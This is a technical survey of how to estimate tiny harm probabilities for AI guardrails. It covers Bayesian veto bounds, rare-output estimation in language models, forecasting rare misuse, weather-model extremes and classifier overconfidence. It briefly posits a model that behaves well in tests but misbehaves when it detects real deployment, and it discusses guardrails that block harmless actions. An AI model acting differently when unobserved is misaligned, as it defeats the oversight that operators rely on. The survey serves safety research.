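Bengio and colleagues formalize the result that overconfident answers become rare as a property they call epistemic caution. For a given ρ, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 1%, for instance, it fails if it reports less than 0.5% when the posterior is more than 1%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions in use on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

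The proof gives no rate for this. A veto threshold of 1 in 100 million requires errors below 5 in a billion. Even if failures are rare, they may occur on the actions that matter. In the example of a million actions, 100 of them novel, a predictor that was overconfident about every novel action would fail on only 1 in 10,000 actions.

The safety argument then bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with always abstaining. The argument groups predictors by how well they score in training. The probability of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

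Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But if the errors had a common cause, the true fraction could be vastly larger. For example, a predictor that fails to recognise emotional dependence might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any would not prove it.

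Most importantly for novel actions, the theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by what really happens. Suppose a new program keeps the only copy of the customer records in the temporary folder, but nothing in the data suggests this. An honest predictor may then rate emptying the folder as safe, and this does not count as a failure under the theorem, because the posterior probability of harm is low too. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The earlier bound did cover mistakes from a lack of data, since it limited the harm probability under the true theory.

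## Estimating the probability of a language model's rarest outputs

A Bayesian guardrail has to estimate harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Low-probability estimation avoids that difficulty because the researcher has the complete model and knows the exact distribution of its inputs. Every output therefore has a definite probability, which the researcher could calculate with enough computing power. The only obstacle is that the output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

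Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this problem for small language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest score, so the output depends only on the input. The task is to estimate

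P(*M*(*x*) = *t*), with *x* drawn from *D*,

where *M*(*x*) is the model's output for the input *x*, *t* is a target token and *D* is the input distribution. The targets are ordinary tokens that stand in for dangerous behaviour.

The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They then chose targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

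### Finding the output and reweighting it

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution, in which the target output is more common, then corrects for the change. Each input *x* that produces the target counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one. The estimate is the average over all the inputs drawn.

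Suppose an input consists of three independent words, and the model produces the target only if all three are "red". Each word is "red" one time in a thousand, so the true probability is 1 in a billion. Suppose we instead draw inputs in which each word is "red" half of the time. An eighth of them produce the target, and each of these counts as (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, so the average matches the true probability of 1 in a billion. With a thousand such inputs, the estimate has a typical error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 143 billion inputs to be as accurate.

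Finding a good *q* is the hard part. One of Wu and Hilton's methods, ITGIS, calculates how much each token in each position raises the target's score on average, and makes the tokens that raise it more common. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Their other method, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

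Either search can miss a route to the output. Suppose that inputs starting with "heron" also produce the target, and that they make up one input in 10 million. The true probability is then about 101 in a billion. The new distribution makes these inputs half as common, because "red" now takes up half of the draws, so a run of a thousand inputs has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including one. Almost every run gives an estimate of about 1 in a billion, which is a hundred times too low, yet the error estimated from the spread of the samples is still 8%. The estimate is correct on average only because the few runs that include "heron" give estimates that average about 20,000 times the true probability.

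### Extrapolating from inside the model

Activation extrapolation estimates the target's probability without needing an input that produces it. It fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or to its output scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model outputs the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, where this should work better than a search. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that hash.

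The simplest version records the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and fits a bell curve to it. Suppose the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target when the gap reaches zero, six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve gives this a probability of 1 in a billion. A Student-t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails, gives 1.8 in a million for the same average and standard deviation. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,800, but under either distribution, 65,536 samples would probably not include the target once.

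A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, but QLD ensures only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker property. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved for a while and then levelled off, but remained worse than those from importance sampling.

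To compare the methods, they used a score that depends only on *r*, the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is *r* − ln *r* − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, however small the true probability is. The Brier score would hardly register either error. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
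| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but not well. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or all 3.8 times too low. The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real user would not have.

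### A different score reverses the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, on the same models, inputs and range of probabilities. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *e*, their loss is

∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, taken from *p* to *e*,

multiplied by *p*^(α−2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the relative cost of underestimates. At 1.5, being ten times too low costs about as much as being ten times too high. At 2, underestimates cost more, and with ε at zero the loss is identical to Wu and Hilton's.

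Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which reaches the rare output in stages. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the level already reached, and repeats until the target appears. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept. A probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 in 10 billion.

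With α at 1.5, the average loss on the four-layer model was 28 for GA-AMLS and 47 for QLD, compared with 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. The importance-sampling methods fell to last place because they often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. With α at 2, QLD's loss of 857 was well below GA-AMLS's 4,547 because QLD tends to overestimate. A guardrail's operator would probably prefer α at 2, since a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, but a method that avoids misses by overestimating will also block harmless actions.

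None of the methods is accurate for individual targets. The errors of GA-AMLS had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the setting, so a typical error was a factor of 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst. Repeating the calculation does not expose these errors, because five runs on the same target usually agreed closely. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance.

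Parulekar and Liu trace some of the worst underestimates to the assumed shape of the tail. GA-AMLS moves its copies according to a distribution fitted to the activations. On 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the targets. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom reduced this to 8%. An operator without the true probabilities could not directly tell which distribution was right. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%.

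### Whole answers from larger models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers from chat models, which are much closer to what a guardrail would check than a single token from a four-layer model. They held the request fixed and estimated how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. For *q*, they used an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

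Such rare answers matter when a model gets many requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 test requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. They found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

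The choice of input distribution matters just as much. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a staged method similar to GA-AMLS to estimate how often random strings of tokens cause runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated the strings from a second model's vocabulary, and changing that second model could change the estimate greatly. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 55% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues conclude that the probability describes the model and the input distribution together, and that their figures do not predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

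They checked some of their estimates against direct sampling and claim accuracy only within the range those checks tested. For whole answers, the evidence covers probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but a guardrail may need reliable estimates of probabilities as small as 1 in 100 million when an agent takes a million actions.

### Forecasting the worst query in a larger deployment

Developers also want to know what will happen when a model gets far more queries than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. This number carries information even when every sampled answer is harmless. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. They find that, for large *n*, it roughly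 follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this relation if the scores −ln(−ln *p*) have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues estimate *c* and *k* from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the law it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query and about 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. But if the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, a tenth as large, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be about 0.03%, roughly a fiftieth as large.

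To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of several kinds of misuse and made forecasts from small subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the average error for this maximum was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the ten with the highest probabilities. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact text, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of the same harmful answer.

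Forecasts like these could help a developer decide whether to release a model or how many queries to allow. They are less useful for vetoing individual actions, because they predict how bad the worst query will be without identifying it. The tests also covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, while popular models get billions of queries.

### Lower bounds can condemn but not clear

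An estimate can be wrong in either direction, so a proven bound would be better. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes one for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program searches the tree for answers that a classifier labels harmful and adds up their probabilities. Even if the search is poor, the sum is a lower bound on the true harm probability, because any harmful answers it missed can only add to the total.

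Suppose the program has explored answers with a total probability of 70%, and the harmful ones among them have a total probability of 2 in a million. The harm probability is then at least 2 in a million, so the guardrail should block the action if the veto threshold is 1 in a million. But if the harmful answers found so far have a total probability of only 1 in a billion, that doesn't justify allowing the action, because the unexplored 30% could all be harmful. Allowing the action requires an upper bound below the threshold, and the tree gives one only when the unexplored and harmful answers together have a probability below 1 in a million.

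The gap between the lower bound and the upper limit can be very wide. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, one prompt in the experiments had a lower bound of about 4 in 10³⁴, while the upper limit from ordinary sampling was 26%. The highest lower bound in any experiment was 1.3 in a million, with an upper limit of 10%. More sampling would reduce the upper limits, but by the rule of three, an upper limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million answers to the same prompt, all harmless.

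Importance sampling has the same asymmetry. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is 20 or more times too high is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on the true probability with 95% confidence. Multiplying it by a fixed number doesn't give a general upper limit, because the estimate can be too low by any factor if the search misses "heron".

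The proof in Nazeri and colleagues also assumes the classifier's labels are correct. In most of their experiments the classifier was a short list of forbidden words, so it would flag a harmless answer that contained one. The problem is worse for actions, because the text of a command often doesn't determine whether it does harm, as in the example of the office assistant's temporary folder.

### When inputs come from outside the distribution

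Except for the lower bounds from the tree of answers, which each cover only a single prompt, all of these calculations assume that the inputs in deployment follow the distribution *D* that the researcher specified. In importance sampling, the assumption enters through *p*(*x*), the weight given to each input. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when this assumption fails. Activation extrapolation assumes that new inputs produce activations from the fitted distribution.

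If the real distribution never makes an input more than *K* times as likely as *D* does, the real probability of the output is at most *K* times its probability under *D*. For example, if *K* is 1,000, an output with a probability of 1 in a billion under *D* has a real probability of at most 1 in a million. No finite *K* exists if the real distribution includes an input to which *D* gives zero probability. The model could produce the harmful output every time it received that input, and the probability under *D* would be the same. If an attacker finds one harmful input and sends it repeatedly, *K* becomes enormous and the bound is of little use.

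Wu and Hilton suggest making *D* wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. The model they have in mind behaves well in tests and misbehaves only when it finds signs that it is in real use. Under such a *D*, novel inputs become rare ones, but the probabilities to be estimated become far smaller. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if *D* makes all strings of ten tokens equally likely, each string has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷. To rule out a single dangerous string, an estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero.

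## Forecasting weather beyond the historical record

A researcher who estimates the probability of a language model's rare outputs has to choose the distribution of inputs. In weather forecasting, the inputs come from the atmosphere, and a warming climate keeps producing temperatures higher than any on record. Forecasters can see within days what happened, including any extremes they failed to predict. This makes weather the largest public test of learned probabilities for events outside the range of the training data.

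A conventional forecast simulates the atmosphere by solving its equations of motion. A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network trained on several decades of past weather. Either method can produce a forecast ensemble, a set of possible futures. If London exceeds its July record in 10 of 50 futures, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines tail calibration exactly. Let *Y* be the outcome, *t* a high threshold such as the record temperature, and *F*(*t*) the forecast probability that *Y* is at most *t*. A forecast with a calibrated tail correctly predicts both how often *Y* exceeds *t* and by how much.

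The occurrence ratio is

P(*Y* > *t*) / E[1 − *F*(*t*)],

the true frequency of exceedances divided by the average forecast probability. It should approach 1 as *t* rises. If the forecasts for a year add up to 100 expected records and 148 occur, the ratio is 1.48, so the probabilities were too low.

Severity concerns how far the outcome goes once it has passed *t*. Its position in the forecast's tail is

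(*F*(*Y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)),

and over many exceedances these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the record is 40°C, and the forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 40°C and a 4% chance of more than 42°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, its position is 0.6, because 60% of the forecast's probability above the record lies below 42°C. If most positions are close to 1, the forecasts make extremes too mild.

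Neither condition implies the other. A forecast that halves the probability of every outcome above *t* has the right severity but an occurrence ratio of 2. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose information is unrelated to the outcome. Its exceedance probabilities are right on average at every threshold, but extreme events are far more severe than forecast.

### Why scores cannot certify a tail

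Forecasters usually compare ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most *z*" over all values of *z*. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, meaning no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. Allen and colleagues show that combining several scores does not help.

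Like the Brier score, the CRPS may penalize a forecast very little even when it gets a probability wrong by a huge factor. Suppose the rain from most storms follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 mm, but one storm in a thousand comes from an exponential distribution with an average of 30 mm. A forecaster who doesn't know about these heavier storms puts the chance of more than 200 mm at about 2 in a billion. The true chance is about 1.3 in a million, roughly 600 times higher. Yet the forecaster's expected CRPS is only one part in a million worse than a perfect forecaster's. If the heavier storms are rarer, the penalty is even smaller, but the forecast is still far too low for heavy enough rain. Scores that count only values above a threshold have the same weakness, because the error can lie well above the threshold.

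### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts by whether they predicted the disasters that happened. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way discredits good forecasters and rewards those who always predict calamity.

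In one example, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and noise, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecast is the predictable part, and an "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 outcomes, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that scoring only extreme outcomes doesn't penalise exaggeration, because nobody checks the forecast when no disaster happens. A company that reviewed only its accidents would likewise favour a guardrail that blocks everything.

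The same example shows that even a perfect forecast of the average underestimates extremes, and by more the more extreme they are, which looks like a failure to extrapolate. When the outcome is *y*, the forecast is on average only *y*/3, because the rest was unpredictable noise. The average shortfall is about 1.3 when the outcome is 2 and 2 when the outcome is 3.

### Do learned models fail on records?

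In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by removing strong cyclones from a model's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains none. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones worldwide, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

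All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. The average score therefore did not reveal this failure. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one basin had some skill there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, on the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, calls this kind of transfer "translocation".

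*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on real records instead of removing data. An event counted as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for its place and calendar month. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell separately. The study compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

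The learned models mostly did better than HRES across all weather, but on records HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, possibly because they share training data. To address the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES did better again. One of them, Sebastian Engelke, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

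The main reply was that the study compared two kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, while HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is 36°C in half of the possible futures and 42°C in the other half. The average is 39°C, so the learned model never forecasts a record. A single simulation forecasts a record half of the time, so it predicts half of the records that occur, and half of its record forecasts are false alarms. The simulation looks better on records, although it contains no more information than the learned model's forecast.

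*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested this by recalibrating every model's forecasts in the same way. The learned models then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. In October 2026 Zhang joined some of the critics for a joint comparison. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms for heat records in 2022:

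| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES ranked first when errors were measured only on records that occurred. At longer lead times, it ranked last under a score that also counts false alarms and penalises them three times as much as misses of the same size. The models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration. Forecasters can correct a miscalibrated model if they have enough past records to learn the correction from.

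### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Deterministic models give no probabilities, so these comparisons do not show whether learned probabilities remain reliable beyond the record. In May, Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected learned ensembles would have similar limits. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one over land in 2022.

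| Ensemble | Occurrence ratio for heat records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The occurrence ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges in the last column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The learned ensembles also forecast severity correctly, since the records' positions in the forecast tails were within two percentage points of an even spread. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

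The last row shows the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, but it did so by forecasting about 39% more records than occurred. The share of missed records therefore isn't enough on its own to compare the ensembles. The Brier score is stronger evidence because it covers all cases, including those without a record. WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

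The models' scores also depend on which temperature data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of the European Centre's own forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Readings from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the learned models, but 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of a learned ensemble, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Small differences in measurement change which events count as records, even though they hardly affect an average. A guardrail has the same problem if two reasonable definitions of harm classify half of the rare cases differently.

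### Further beyond the record

Because a record broken by a tenth of a degree is barely outside past experience, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, moved the threshold outward in steps, measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. They compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, scoring them mainly against ERA5. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage on a CRPS restricted to the tail grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

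The probabilities were poor that far out. The physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times as many of these deep heat records as occurred. Two learned ensembles predicted more than twice as many as occurred, and the other two, including WeatherNext 2, predicted only about two thirds as many. An ensemble can therefore beat its rival by a wide margin and still be badly calibrated. These ratios are uncertain because only 28 such cases occurred in the whole year, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

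At the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics-based ensemble came from giving less probability to heat records that did not happen. On the 28 deepest events, its full forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. A guardrail is mainly meant to prevent misses, though fewer false alarms are also valuable. Results for cold records were more encouraging, because at the same lead time all four learned ensembles also did better than the physics-based ensemble on the deepest events that occurred. For wind ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast more than five times as many deep records as occurred and had a worse Brier score than the physics-based ensemble.

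The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records in one study and far too many deep records in the other. The studies used different grids, reference data and thresholds, so the results do not contradict each other. But Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the learned models' growing advantage for heat may come from a mismatch between the physics-based model's climate and ERA5's.

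Forecasts of tropical cyclones can also be good in some respects and bad in others. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* They could compare FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of these, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went. But its peak winds were too weak, and its ensemble spread was miscalibrated. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN's winds remained close to ERA5's even though its developers had later trained it on better data. The study covers only storms that formed, so it can't measure how often the models predict storms that never form.

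Learned models need not forecast cyclone winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later.

### Probabilities too small to count

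An ensemble of 50 can only give probabilities in steps of 2%. If none of its members breaks the record, the formula for harmless trials allows the model's own probability to be as high as 5.8%. A guardrail with a veto threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have to classify this result as safe or unsafe without enough information to do so. With WeatherNext 2, which has 64 members, even a rule that issued a warning whenever at least one member broke the record would have missed 9 to 17% of the heat records.

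An occurrence ratio near 1 does not contradict this, because the ratio compares totals. Records made up about 0.3% of all cases in the study by Wessel and colleagues, counting each land cell twice a day. Most forecasts gave records a probability at or near zero, while a few, made when a heatwave was already on its way, gave them a high probability. Those few can make the total right even if the zeros should have been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

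Larger ensembles can express smaller probabilities. WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 members, which allows steps of 0.1%, but an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million would appear on average only once in about 100 million members. Adding members also only makes the estimate of the model's own distribution more precise, including its mistakes. Forecasters can instead fit a smooth curve to the members, but then the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The corrected ensemble in the table used a bell curve, and Wessel and colleagues suspect that its tail was too heavy for record temperatures.

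In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate much smaller probabilities. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that takes little enough computing to run 50,000 times, so they could check their estimates. They trained a neural network on 100 simulated years and first drew 50,000 samples directly from it. These samples gave the wrong frequencies for heatwaves, even for those that recur every few decades.

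They then used the same network only as a guide. They started 400 PlaSim simulations and paused them at intervals so the network could forecast which ones were heading for a heatwave. The algorithm copied the promising simulations, dropped others and corrected the final probability for the copying. This gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. A network whose probabilities are wrong can therefore still help find rare cases, provided a trusted simulator determines how probable they are. For an office assistant, the simulator would have to be a copy of the company's systems, and the estimate could be no more accurate than that copy.

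### Training for the tail

Developers can also make tail calibration part of the training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, did this for wind speeds in the United Kingdom. Instead of minimising only the average score, they minimised

average score + γ × tail miscalibration,

where the second term measures how far the forecasts are from the right occurrence and severity above a chosen threshold, and γ sets its weight. Without this term, none of their three types of model had a calibrated tail. The types ranged from simple formulas to generative neural networks, and the extra flexibility did not solve the problem. With it, forecasts of extreme winds became more reliable, but forecasts of ordinary winds became less so.

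A guardrail's operator might accept that trade-off, since the veto depends on the dangerous cases. But the method needs extreme events in the training data. If no outcome there passed the threshold, the measured occurrence ratio is zero whatever the forecasts were, and there are no exceedances from which to judge severity. The extra term then doesn't indicate how large the probability should be.

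### What a novel action lacks

The learned ensembles were trained on many comparable events. A temperature can be a record in London and ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on data from the whole world may have been trained on similar conditions from elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore limit their claim to local records. The closest match to a novel action is the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones from any region, and it failed. FourCastNet is an older model that gives a single forecast, and none of the October studies repeats the experiment with a learned ensemble.

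Weather forecasters also get complete feedback. Within days they learn what happened in every grid cell, including those where they expected nothing, and their forecast does not change the temperature. But when a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm, so nobody can calculate an occurrence ratio for blocked actions.

Finally, the physical laws that govern air are the same on a record-breaking day as on any other, whereas a newly installed program can change what a command does, as in the temporary folder example.

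Operators can partly make up for this by pooling their records. An action that is new in one office may be common in many others, much as a storm unlike any in the Atlantic data may resemble one in the Pacific. Pooling cannot help with an action that nobody has tried.

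## Ensembles of neural networks on shifted images

Researchers who study image classifiers can make their own unfamiliar cases, whereas weather forecasters have to wait for record-breaking weather to test a forecast beyond their data. A classifier gives a probability to every class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Researchers blur photographs or add noise to them in measured steps, without changing the right answer, and compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy at each step. A guardrail that estimates harm is a classifier with two classes, harmful and harmless.

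### Why a network can be confident far from its data

A network gives each class a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Many networks compute the scores with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network gives some class a probability close to 1 for inputs far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

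For a given pattern of active and inactive units, every score is a linear function of the input. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions. A straight line cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so a line going outward eventually stays in one region. From there on, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows with distance, so the softmax function gives the highest-scoring class a probability that approaches 1. The proof fails only in regions where two classes' scores have identical slopes, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

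Suppose the score for "harmless" exceeds the score for "harmful" by 3*d* at a distance *d* from the origin. The harm probability is then 1/(1 + e^(3*d*)), which is 4.7% at a distance of 1, 0.25% at 2 and 3 in 10 million at 5. If all the training data lie within a distance of 2, the last figure is based only on extrapolating the linear trend. In another direction, the score for "harmful" may be higher, and the guardrail would then block harmless actions because their predicted harm probability would be similarly close to 1.

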